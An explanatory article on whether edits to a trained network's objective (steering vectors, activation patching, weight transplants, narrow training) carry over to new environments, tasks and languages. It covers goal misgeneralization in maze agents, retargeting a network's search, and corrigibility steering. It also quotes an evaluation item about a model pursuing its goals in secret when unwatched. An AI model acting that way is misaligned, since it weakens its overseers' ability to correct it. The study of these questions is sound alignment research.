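# Does an edited objective hold in new environments and tasks?

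## What it means to edit an objective and test it elsewhere

An objective edit is a change to a trained neural network's activations or weights that is meant to make the network pursue a different target. Researchers usually find the edit using a small set of cases, perhaps a few dozen mazes or a few hundred prompts, and check that it works on those cases. This doesn't show whether the network will still pursue the new target in a maze, task or language that wasn't used to find the edit. That matters to anyone who hopes to correct a system's aims by editing it, because most of the inputs the system later receives will be ones nobody tested.

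### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input once training stops. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input, so they change from one input to the next.

A policy network takes an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and returns a probability for each available move. Developers normally train it by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what happens in the game and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward moves more likely. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program generates whole answers by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text. Either kind of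 network is an agent when it chooses a series of actions in an environment.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Even so, a single layer about halfway through the network produces 32,768 activations for every image of a maze.

### When a network pursues an objective

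None of those numbers is labelled "goal", so researchers mostly infer objectives from behaviour. The usual sign is that the network reaches the same target by different routes from different starting points. A memorised list of moves can look just as purposeful until someone changes the starting point. Animal psychologists use much the same test. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a version in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, that counts as evidence of a goal, but if it keeps running there, it has a habit.

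*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises some target than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for one choice between two options), one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

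A mouse that always turns left scores 0 on the formula in that corridor, since it finds the cheese only half the time. If the cheese is at the left end on every trial, the same mouse scores 0.69, as a perfect cheese-seeker would. The score differs only because the mouse was observed in a different set of situations.

Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent may miss a target for lack of skill. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and add that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate text grids to a goal square. It did worse on larger and more cluttered grids, which is consistent with limited skill. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid,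 or swapped its start and goal. Adding a useless key had more effect. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward it.

### Five ways to edit

Three kinds of objective edit change activations but not weights, so they last only while someone applies them. The simplest overwrites a single activation. Mini and colleagues did this in a part of their network that tracks the position of a piece of cheese, and the agent often walked to the position implied by the new value. The second copies activations from another run. Researchers run the network on a second maze with the cheese elsewhere, save some of the activations, and paste them into the run on the first maze. The third adds a steering vector, usually the difference between a network's activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. For a language model, one set might hold polite replies and the other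 rude ones. Adding the difference during later conversations, multiplied by a number called the steering strength, should make the replies more polite.

The other two make lasting changes to the weights. In a weight transplant, researchers copy some of the weights of one network into another of the same shape. For example, they could train one of two identical maze agents to seek a red square, then copy one of its layers into the other agent and test whether that agent also seeks the red square. Narrow training resumes training on a small, one-sided set of examples, such as code with security holes and nothing else. Its effects can spread beyond the kind of example in the set, which challenges the assumption that edits stay local.

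### Goal misgeneralization

Before researchers began editing objectives, they had already found that a learned objective can fail to carry over to new environments. The best-known case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated game levels for 200 million time steps. In one game the agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the agent still navigated unfamiliar mazes well, but it went to the upper right corner. In a second game, where a coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run right and generally ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

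In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. Langosco and colleagues call the goal that the reward describes the intended objective, and the goal that the agent's behaviour suggests the behavioural objective. To tell a wrong goal from incompetence, they compare how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. In the first, the agent seeks a goal, and the probability is averaged over possible goals. In the second, the agent has no goal and follows a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move, and the probability is averaged over such rules. If reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the agent counts as misgeneralizing. They tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that a goal-seeking agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for one that led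 neatly to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable outside such toy grids, and it also needs a list of candidate goals in advance.

This failure can be partial. Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, the agents became better at finding cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues studied one of these intermediate agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge, and the agent reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, were enough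 to predict its choice 82% of the time. So the same weights led the agent to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, depending a good deal on the layout.

More recently, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and partly reduced it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built a similar maze, with the cheese usually in the top left corner, and varied the share of training levels in which it was elsewhere. Their theory explains why a small share is not enough. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in only one level in a hundred, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that allows a shortfall of that size can still produce this policy.

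In their maze, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. They then tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between what the agent earned and what the best possible agent would have earned. A corner-seeking agent has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often. All the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels were of this kind, and some did so with fewer. These methods need an estimate of the best achievable score, and in a harder game with keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. The methods also can't show the agent more of a kind of level that never turns up, unless they can create new levels.

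Further training doesn't always fully erase an earlier objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on one object first and a different one afterwards. They then put two objects at a time in a maze, in 276 pairings, and counted which object each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent. But after the second stage of training, agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them.

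Two goals can produce identical behaviour in one set of situations and different behaviour in another. This can happen outside mazes too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn either to predict the truth or to predict what a human engineer would say, and the two goals lead to different answers only on code designed to fool the engineer.

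Edits have the same problem. If an edit sends a maze agent to a red square in thirty mazes, and the square is in the upper half of all thirty, then "go to the red square" and "go up" both fit the evidence, whatever researchers call the edit. But editing differs from training. Training builds a goal out of whatever the training levels contain, whereas an activation edit uses machinery the network already has, which it may have learned from many thousands of varied mazes. An edit found on thirty mazes could therefore generalize much further than thirty examples would seem to justify, but this has to be tested.

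### Discovery sets and held-out sets

Such an experiment must keep two sets of data separate. The discovery set is all the data that researchers use to find, tune or select an edit, including the data on which they choose its layer and strength. The held-out set consists of situations that played no part in any of this. Data used only for tuning is easy to mistake for held-out data. For example, Mini and colleagues adjusted the size of their single-activation edit by hand on one maze, so that maze belongs to the discovery set even though nobody trained anything on it. Prompts also belong to the discovery set if someone tries forty combinations of layer and strength on them and keeps the best.

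A held-out test can differ from the discovery set in four ways:

- Layout: the environment is of the same kind but in another arrangement, such as a maze with different walls or a different starting square.
- Task family: the test comes from a different group of tasks, with its own rules and kinds of goal. An edit found in mazes might face a driving game, or one found on multiple-choice questions about honesty might face questions about caution.
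- Input format or wording: the substance stays the same while its presentation changes, for instance from a multiple-choice question to an open one.
- Language: the researcher finds the edit in English, say, and tests it in Chinese.

A change that looks superficial to a person can matter a great deal. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) gives an early example, though it edited facts rather than goals. One method it tested, ROME, rewrites a language model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. After edits in English, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both English and Chinese scored about 95 on equivalent questions in English and about 27 on their Chinese counterparts, by the more forgiving of the paper's two measures.

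Fact editing also provides terms for evaluating an edit outside its discovery set. Generality, as *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) uses the term, is whether an edit holds on equivalent inputs, such as rewordings. For a maze agent, these could be new layouts. Locality is whether behaviour outside the edit's intended scope stays the same, which for a language model means giving the same answers as before (*Editing Large Language Models*, 2023). Portability is whether what follows from the edit also changes. In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a model that has learned the name of a new US president should also give the right party. Similarly, if a maze agent's new target were behind a locked door, a portable edit would make the agent fetch the key first.

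## The view that one edit can redirect a system in every situation

The most optimistic view of objective edits is that a capable system keeps its target separate from the skills it uses to reach targets, so changing the target redirects those skills in every situation, tested or not. The maze agent, for example, would fetch the key to reach its new target even if nobody had ever tested the edit on a locked door.

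### Retargeting the search

The best-known statement of this view is *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Wentworth noticed that many alignment proposals describe a complicated scheme, then add that it would work better with great interpretability tools, which show what a network computes inside. He argued that with tools that good, researchers could drop the scheme and align the system directly.

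John Wentworth's proposal, which he calls retargeting the search, rests on two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind end up with much the same concepts if they learn from the same world. If so, the system will probably have an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system. Researchers would then find the concept and the search, and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

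Search here means any process that takes a goal from a wide range and returns a plan for reaching it. The process need not try plans at random and keep the best. A route planner is a small example, since it accepts any start and destination.

There are two reasons to expect training to produce a single procedure that accepts many goals. First, training on varied problems rewards general solutions and tends to favour compact ones, and one procedure for many goals is more compact than a separate procedure for each. A compact solution uses fewer weights and leaves the rest free to vary, so it occurs in more of the possible networks. Second, the procedure has to change its own goal as it works. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same problem with a different destination. This second reason is the better one for expecting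 the goal to be represented separately from the procedure that pursues it.

### From a separate target to unseen situations

A route planner calculates each route from a map and a destination, so someone who changes the destination doesn't have to test the change from every address. A driver who has only memorized one route has no separate destination setting that can be changed in this way.

The same reasoning works for a network. Suppose its action is *a* = *S*(*g*, *m*(*x*)), where *x* is what the system observes, *m*(*x*) is its internal picture of the situation, *g* is its stored target, and *S* is the search that turns a picture and a target into an action. An edit replaces *g* with a new target *g′* and leaves *S* and *m* alone. In a new situation *x′*, the system's action is therefore *S*(*g′*, *m*(*x′*)), an expression that does not include the discovery set. If *m* represented *x′*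 accurately before the edit, it still does, and if *S* is general, it works as well for the new target as for the old one.

The search also derives subgoals from the edited target, which is why the agent would fetch the key. While the agent does so, the search's current target is "key", so the edit has to change only the outermost target. An edit that forced every step of the search towards the red square would stop the agent from ever going for the key.

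The conclusion is only as good as the four premises behind it, and different kinds of experiment test different premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system contains a general search | It can pursue only goals it has practised | Whether edited game agents and robots take up unpractised targets, including ones with prerequisites |
| The target sits apart from the skills | An edit damages skills, or the situation changes the target back | Attempts to find stored goals in game agents; edited maze agents in new layouts |
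| The whole system reads that one target | The old target returns in some situations | Edited language models in new answer formats, task framings and languages |
| Researchers can write the target in the system's own format | The new target matches the intended one only near the discovery set | Tests of generality and portability; tests at several steering strengths |

Narrow training is relevant to whether the whole system reads one target. If training a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code changes how it behaves in unrelated conversations, the training must have altered something the model uses both in those conversations and when writing code, though that need not be a target.

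*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), a later account of the same programme, includes a short argument that the written target doesn't have to be perfect. Let *U* score outcomes by what the designers want and *V* score them by the target they wrote, and suppose the two scores never differ by more than ε. Let *x* be the outcome the system picks, which has the highest *V* score, and let *y* be the outcome the designers would most like. Then *U*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*x*) − ε ≥ *V*(*y*) − ε ≥ *U*(*y*) − 2ε, so the system falls short of the best possible result by at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 in the target lowers the result by at most 0.1.

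But the bound has to hold everywhere. If *U* and *V* agree only on the thirty mazes of a discovery set, the argument gives no guarantee for any other maze. The 2023 plan gives the example of a Soviet factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. Nail counts may have tracked what the planners wanted until the factory began to aim for a high count.

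### What would count as failure

Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption in his 2022 proposal could be false. The system may not already have a concept that matches the target, so researchers might have to compose the target from concepts it does have. Some targets will be easier to compose than others, and he guesses that "user intention" is likelier to work than "human values". Researchers would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, while it was still forming, so even on this view one edit might not last through further training. He also wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because aiming one at almost the right target could be disastrous.

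He argues that if the assumptions fail, the complicated schemes would probably have the same problem, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway. These are reasons to pursue the research, but they don't help predict whether an edit to an existing system will hold.

It is harder to say which experiment would change his mind. The 2023 plan considers retargeting a network with edits like those of ROME, the fact-editing method that carried over poorly from English to Chinese, and concludes that such techniques "just don't work all that robustly". It attributes this to researchers picking a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction among the activations, and assuming that the network uses it to represent concepts, when they should be discovering which units the network actually uses. By that reasoning, a steering vector that works in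 some mazes and fails in others doesn't refute the proposal, because the failure could mean either that the network has no separate target or that the researchers edited it clumsily.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still has retargeting the search as its final step. It names natural abstraction as the main bottleneck and describes the effort to find the next advance there as "very exploratory". More than three years after proposing retargeting, Wentworth was still working on the theory he thinks a good edit requires.

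*Searching for Search* (2022) questions the premises of this view, pointing out that nobody has a clear definition of search that covers more than the familiar examples, and that researchers know very little about which algorithms neural networks learn. Another objection is that efficient search depends on shortcuts made for one goal. A chess program combines search with rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, those rules would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. The standard reply is that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever square one wants to reach. This reply is convincing for mazes but less so for chess, and a trained network could resemble either.

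There is some evidence that networks can learn to search. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes other researchers' work on a game agent that plans many steps ahead by searching from both ends of the problem, even though nobody built a planner into it. Retargeting is infeasible in the agent's environment, so the finding supports the first premise in the table but does not test the other three.

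The system's concepts may also be a poor fit for what people care about. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), a system could have internal concepts for these things that are still very fuzzy. A commenter on the 2025 update suggests that ideas such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so they may not be natural for an AI with a different design. This matters less for "go to the red square" than for "be kind", so an edit could work in every maze without showing how an edit for kindness would behave.

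### The algebraic value editing conjecture

Alex Turner led the team that ran the maze experiments and found that subtracting one vector from the agent's activations made it largely ignore the cheese. Based on this result, he proposed in early 2023 that language models might respond to similar treatment. His algebraic value editing conjecture is that simple vector arithmetic can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. His example is a "niceness vector", a steering vector taken from prompts that do and don't lead a model to offer nice completions.

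Turner explains the idea with a thought experiment. Researchers record a person's brain activity while they watch television at home and smell a doughnut, then record it again without the doughnut. Later, when the person is at work, the researchers add the difference to their brain activity, and the person wants to eat more doughnuts. The edit therefore has to transfer to a different situation. Turner also suggests that the two recordings need not differ by much. If the person is slightly less opposed to being nice in one situation than in another, the difference gives a direction, and adding it with a large steering strength might make them nice. Similarly, researchers might subtract reasoning about deception from a model that always does some of it.

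He was also excited about combining vectors. If *n* vectors combine cleanly and each can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ versions of the model. With five settings for each vector (strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out), there are 5ⁿ, which for ten vectors is nearly 9.8 million. Nobody could test every version, so anyone using one would have to rely on each vector's effect carrying over to new combinations as well as new inputs.

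The conjecture requires an added direction to have much the same effect in every situation, an assumption researchers call global linearity. Unlike Wentworth's proposal, it doesn't require a general search or a single stored target, since a model's behaviour might come from many separate influences and a vector could strengthen or weaken one of them. Turner admitted that he didn't know why adding a direction should work even in mazes. He had expected information about wanting to go to a corner to be mixed with information about where the walls were.

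Early in the project, he gave 60% credence to the claim that the method could quickly remove or change influences on a language model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35% because several other vectors had failed on the maze agent. On 9 March he raised it to 65%, citing additional results and related work he had since learned about. His credence that the method would work on agents that play Atari games went from 50% to 30% and then to 80%.

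A sceptical teammate said that if the conjecture were true, the maze agent should have more than one working vector. Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. After five minutes' thought he had an idea, which he gave a 30% chance of working at the first attempt. It worked, producing a vector that draws the agent to the top-right corner. He deserves credit for saying beforehand what would count against his view, but a second vector in the same small network is weak evidence about language models. The swings of 25 and 30 points also suggest that he had little evidence at the time.

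He also gave an 80% chance that the cheese method would work in at least 7 of 14 related maze agents, and later judged that it worked in all of them except one that had never gone out of its way for cheese. But each agent got a vector computed from its own activations, so this shows that the method works across networks, not that one edit keeps working in new situations.

Turner's forecasting questions show what he would have counted as success. He asked readers to predict whether at least one vector would work in language models, whether vectors would combine, and whether it would be hard to make them work without damaging the model's abilities. He also asked whether a vector for truth-telling, love, accepting death or speaking French would change a model's output "in a range of situations". The team planned to settle the answers by its own qualitative judgement. A vector could meet these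 criteria and still fail in most situations that nobody had tried.

In the paper that followed, *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues make a more modest claim. They aim to "predictably alter model behavior" by adding a steering vector that they specify in ordinary language, with no training. They dropped the name "algebraic value editing" because it assumed too much, and a model's output can change in topic or tone without any change in what the model pursues.

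### Whether language models are easier to retarget

The strongest reply to disappointing results from small agents is that small agents are the wrong systems to test. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* directly tested Wentworth's idea in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and found no stored goal that could be rewritten at will. The paper suggests that agents built on language models may be different because, after training on vast amounts of text, they may have learned goals about anything researchers would want to aim them at.

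A game agent may have no internal representation of a target that its training never involved, and researchers can't write a target in a format that doesn't exist. A language model would avoid this obstacle because its training included descriptions of almost every human aim. It also changes tasks whenever a user changes the instructions. Its weights stay the same when this happens, so the difference must lie in its activations, and an edit could in principle reproduce that difference.

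None of this shows that a model represents its current task in one place or that the whole model uses that representation. A model might follow the same instruction through different mechanisms in a poem, a piece of code and a conversation in Chinese, so an edit found on poems might fail on the other two. When a model represents many goals, researchers also have more ways to pick the wrong one. For example, a vector that only makes a model more formal might seem to make it more honest on every prompt used to find the vector.

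## The view that an edit works only near the cases it was found on

People who hold this view expect that a vector that works on every discovery prompt will usually fail elsewhere. They doubt that a trained network has a single target that all its behaviour depends on. If it doesn't, an edit changes only whatever produced the behaviour in the discovery set, and the old behaviour continues everywhere else. There are three reasons to expect this, and any of them could be right without the others.

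### Goals that depend on the context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend. Those thoughts then come up more readily in similar situations. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms in this way and is active only in certain contexts.

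Another of the theory's examples is a baby who likes juice. She first learns to grab a pouch she can see, and later to turn around for one she knows is behind her. Together these habits form a juice shard, which strongly influences her only when juice is around. Other shards form around toys and adults, and what the baby does depends on which shards are active.

Reinforcement learning also strengthens the computations that came before a reward, in the situations where they ran. A trained agent might therefore end up with many influences on its behavior, each specific to certain contexts. The maze agent that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others matches this description better than that of a route planner.

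If so, a steering vector can miss most of what it is meant to change. Suppose a language model flatters people, and one influence makes it agree with their opinions while another makes it praise their poems. A researcher computes a steering vector by comparing flattering and non-flattering conversations about opinions. The poem influence is inactive in both sets, so it adds nothing to the vector, and subtracting the vector does not change it. Narrow training has the same limitation because it adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would have altered the output, which is about zero for weights in an inactive part of the network.

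Turner proposed the algebraic value editing conjecture a few months after shard theory, and the two are compatible up to a point. If a model has a niceness shard, a vector could strengthen it, so someone who believes in shards might well expect vector arithmetic to have some effect. But to make the model nicer in situations unlike those the vector came from, the vector would also have to strengthen the influences active in those new situations, and shard theory gives no reason to expect that.

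Shard theory is hard to test because it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Nearly any behaviour can be described as the product of many shards, so the theory is informative only if the shards pursue different targets. Shard theorists expect that shards able to plan will gain influence over time. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may avoid the sweet shop, so their craving for sweets is rarely triggered or reinforced. If one planning shard came to dominate in every context, the agent would look much like a system with a single target. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to expect edits to have narrow effects in simple agents than in very capable ones.

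One can expect the same thing without assuming shards. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* thinks the systems that matter probably won't have retargetable search. If a system is mostly a set of skills tuned to its training domains, with search playing a small part, an edit has little to retarget.

### Local and global linearity

The second argument is mathematical. Researchers often check a steering vector by adding it at several strengths and seeing whether the behaviour changes steadily. But any smooth curve looks straight if the piece is short enough. Let *f*(*h*) be a score for the behaviour when the network's activations are *h*, let *v* be the steering vector and let *λ* be its strength. For small *λ*,

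*f*(*h* + *λv*) ≈ *f*(*h*) + *λ* ∇*f*(*h*) · *v*

where the gradient ∇*f*(*h*) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. A steady increase at *h* shows only that ∇*f*(*h*) · *v* is positive there. At other activations *h′* the effect depends on ∇*f*(*h′*) · *v*, which can be zero or negative.

Suppose a network has two activations and its score is *h*₁ × *h*₂. An edit adds 1 to *h*₁. Wherever *h*₂ is 1, the edit raises the score by 1, and doubling the edit doubles the effect, so the edit appears to work perfectly. But if *h*₂ is 1 for English prompts and −1 for Chinese ones, the same edit lowers the score by 1 on Chinese prompts.

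*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) argues in an appendix that a vector's success on inputs like those used to find it shows only local linearity. The paper says every continuous function has this property, though strictly the function must be differentiable, since a continuous curve can have corners. Transfer to different inputs requires global linearity, which Turner's conjecture also assumes. The paper adds that even global linearity may not be enough, because people may not recognise the concepts that a model represents linearly, or steering methods may not be able to extract them.

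The argument is a little too strong, because transfer to a particular new setting only requires the direction to work there. A vector that works at large strengths on hundreds of varied prompts has also passed a harder test than the formula for small *λ* suggests. How far "local" extends in a real network has to be measured, and recent measurements suggest that it is often not very far.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, they took eight neutral passages and calculated for each one the direction that would most increase the probability of words associated with the concept. In most of the models, the directions for one concept in two passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.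 They then applied one passage's direction to another passage and measured how well the resulting change in word probabilities matched the concept. In early layers, the transferred direction achieved on average less than 0.1 of the match produced by the second passage's own direction, and in later layers at most 0.4. In a separate experiment, a direction that matched its context badly could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

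This comparison puts steering vectors at a disadvantage. A direction optimised for one passage will pick up details of that passage. Researchers usually average a steering vector over many examples, which should remove some of those details. The experiment also measured word probabilities, not whether the model pursued a goal.

Shafran and Geva found another limit that choosing a different direction would not remove. At strengths that kept the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most probable. Such an edit mostly promotes what is already likely in a given context. It may therefore do least where the unedited model almost never shows the desired behaviour, which is often where people want to correct the model.

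It is clearer in vision models that a concept can have a different direction in each setting. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 networks that turn images into lists of numbers. They looked at changes such as two to three, or clean to dirty, in several kinds of image. The number three, for example, could be a handwritten digit, three raised fingers or three spheres. For each kind, they averaged the differences between matched images to get a direction, then checked whether it fitted other matched pairs better than random ones. It did in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within one kind of image, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across kinds.

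The result depended heavily on the concept. The direction from dog to horse carried over in 99.3% of tests, but the direction from dry to wet did so in only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that this is because a horse keeps its shape in a photograph or a sketch, while more abstract concepts have no constant visual cue. These networks have no goals, and the researchers did not edit them. But if an agent's vision worked this way, an edit that made it seek groups of three could work for fingers and fail for spheres.

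There are similar signs for behaviour in language models. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the changes needed to make a model more corrigible (willing to accept correction) fall into clusters that point in different directions, so any single vector is a compromise between them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works less well when the example pairs for a behaviour give conflicting directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that treating concepts as fixed directions is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

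### Copies that the edit missed

A network could also store one target in several places. Suppose a maze agent stores "cheese" in two places, P and Q, and goes to the target stored in whichever has more influence. In the small mazes of the discovery set, P has 90% of the influence, so overwriting P with "red square" sends the agent to the red square. In large mazes, Q has 80% of the influence, so the agent goes to the cheese even though P still stores "red square".

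Networks do contain backup components. When researchers ablate (switch off) a component of a language model, later components partly restore the output, an effect that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls self-repair or the Hydra effect. One well-studied circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how backup components become active when the components that normally copy the name are switched off.

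Redundancy can also hide components from researchers. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by first removing a known set of components and then measuring which of the others have become important. Someone editing an objective could do the same with the components that store the old target.

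Some self-repair, though, doesn't involve a spare copy. In the name circuit, some components push against the right answer, and they push less once the main components are off. This explains part of the recovery, even if no other component has taken over. The experiments also concern skills such as copying a name. A backup that acts on the same input would usually make the edit look weak on the discovery set, but a copy that matters only in other situations would go unnoticed there. The vision results are closer to that second case, since many of those networks learned the same concept several times, once for each kind of image.

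### Two agents that pass the same tests

A toy example shows why good results on the discovery set can't show that an edit will work elsewhere. Agent A reads its target from a single slot, and the edit writes "red square" there. Agent B instead has ten habits, each of which controls it in one kind of context, and the edit changes three of them. The discovery set contains only those three contexts, so both agents go to the red square in every discovery maze.

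If we draw new tests evenly from all ten contexts, Agent A still succeeds every time, provided it is skilled enough to reach any square. Agent B succeeds 30% of the time. Five independent tests are enough to tell the agents apart, because B passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

B passes every test from the three edited contexts, even if the tests are a thousand held-out mazes. Thirty mazes from one unedited context aren't thirty independent tests either, because a single habit decides the outcome in all of them. How informative the test is therefore depends on how many different contexts it covers.

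An incomplete edit is harder to detect when it has changed more of the habits. If the edit had changed nine of B's ten habits, B would still pass all five tests drawn at random, with each context equally likely, 59% of the time. It would take 29 such tests to bring that chance below 5%. In practice, a researcher would also have no list of the ten contexts to draw from.

### A poor edit or no general target

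People who believe in a single target can reply that an edit that works only in a narrow range of cases may just be a bad edit. The 2023 plan makes a similar point about fact editing.

This view is often plausible. Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours hardly responded to their steering vectors, and they offer several possible explanations. The datasets may have been too small or poor, which would be a flaw in the experiment. The model may not represent the behaviour linearly, which would call for another method. Or what people call one behaviour may be several separate behaviours inside the model, in which case there may be no general target for a better edit to find. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If a concept is missing from the activations at some layer, no steering method can work there. If it is present in a nonlinear form, the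 usual method of taking the difference between two sets of activations fails, though another method might succeed.

Better methods sometimes give better edits. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations, and restricted them to directions that strongly affect the output. This raised the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but often brought the probes only to about the level of ordinary difference vectors. The tests used 16 neutral sentence openings, so the gain shows that the edits became stronger, not that they work in a wider range of cases.

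Sonthalia and colleagues' results also support the reply. Networks with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have directions that carried over between kinds. For the change from two to three, one network trained to sort images into labelled categories failed to carry the direction over in 8 of 12 pairings, while CLIP, trained to match images with captions, failed in none. They don't claim that one property causes the other, but the pattern suggests that separate versions of a concept can merge in better models. An edit's narrow reach in one network may therefore be a poor guide to its reach in another.

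A better editing method could help toy agent A without any new data, but it would not help toy agent B. Suppose the first edit to agent A was so imprecise that it worked in only three of the ten contexts. A better method could make the edit work in the other seven, because agent A reads the same slot in all ten. Agent B's success rate would stay at 30% until the researcher added discovery data from a fourth context, which would raise it to 40%.

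## The view that reach depends on the behaviour and the data

The third view is that edits transfer to varying degrees. An edit for one behaviour may work in almost any setting, while an edit for another may fail even on questions much like the ones it came from. Researchers can partly predict how well an edit will transfer. This view came from measurements and leaves open whether a network has one target or many. The same network could have a single target for some behaviours and a collection of habits for others.

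Much of the evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who in 2024 built steering vectors from 40 datasets in two older chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

### From multiple-choice questions to a steerability score

Most of the datasets each cover one trait, such as interest in music or desire for power, and contain 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote. Each question has two options, one of which shows the trait. For the trait "believes it is not being watched by humans", one question asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better in secret, and "Yes" shows the trait.

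Tan and colleagues gave the model each question twice, once followed by the option that shows the trait and once by the other option. Each time, they recorded the activations at the option's letter in one layer of the network. The steering vector is the average difference between the two recordings:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*x*, *y*₊) − *a*(*x*, *y*₋)]

Here *x* is a question, *y*₊ and *y*₋ are the options with and without the trait, *a* is the list of activations, and the sum runs over all *n* questions. The researchers randomised whether "A" or "B" was the option with the trait, so that any fixed difference between the two letters would cancel out.

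The researchers used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector and 10% to choose the layer. They tested on the other half, but those questions were very similar to the discovery set. In each model, one layer worked best for most datasets, so they always used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. When they searched the layers again for the datasets with the worst results, the best layer was almost always the same, so a badly chosen layer probably doesn't explain the failures.

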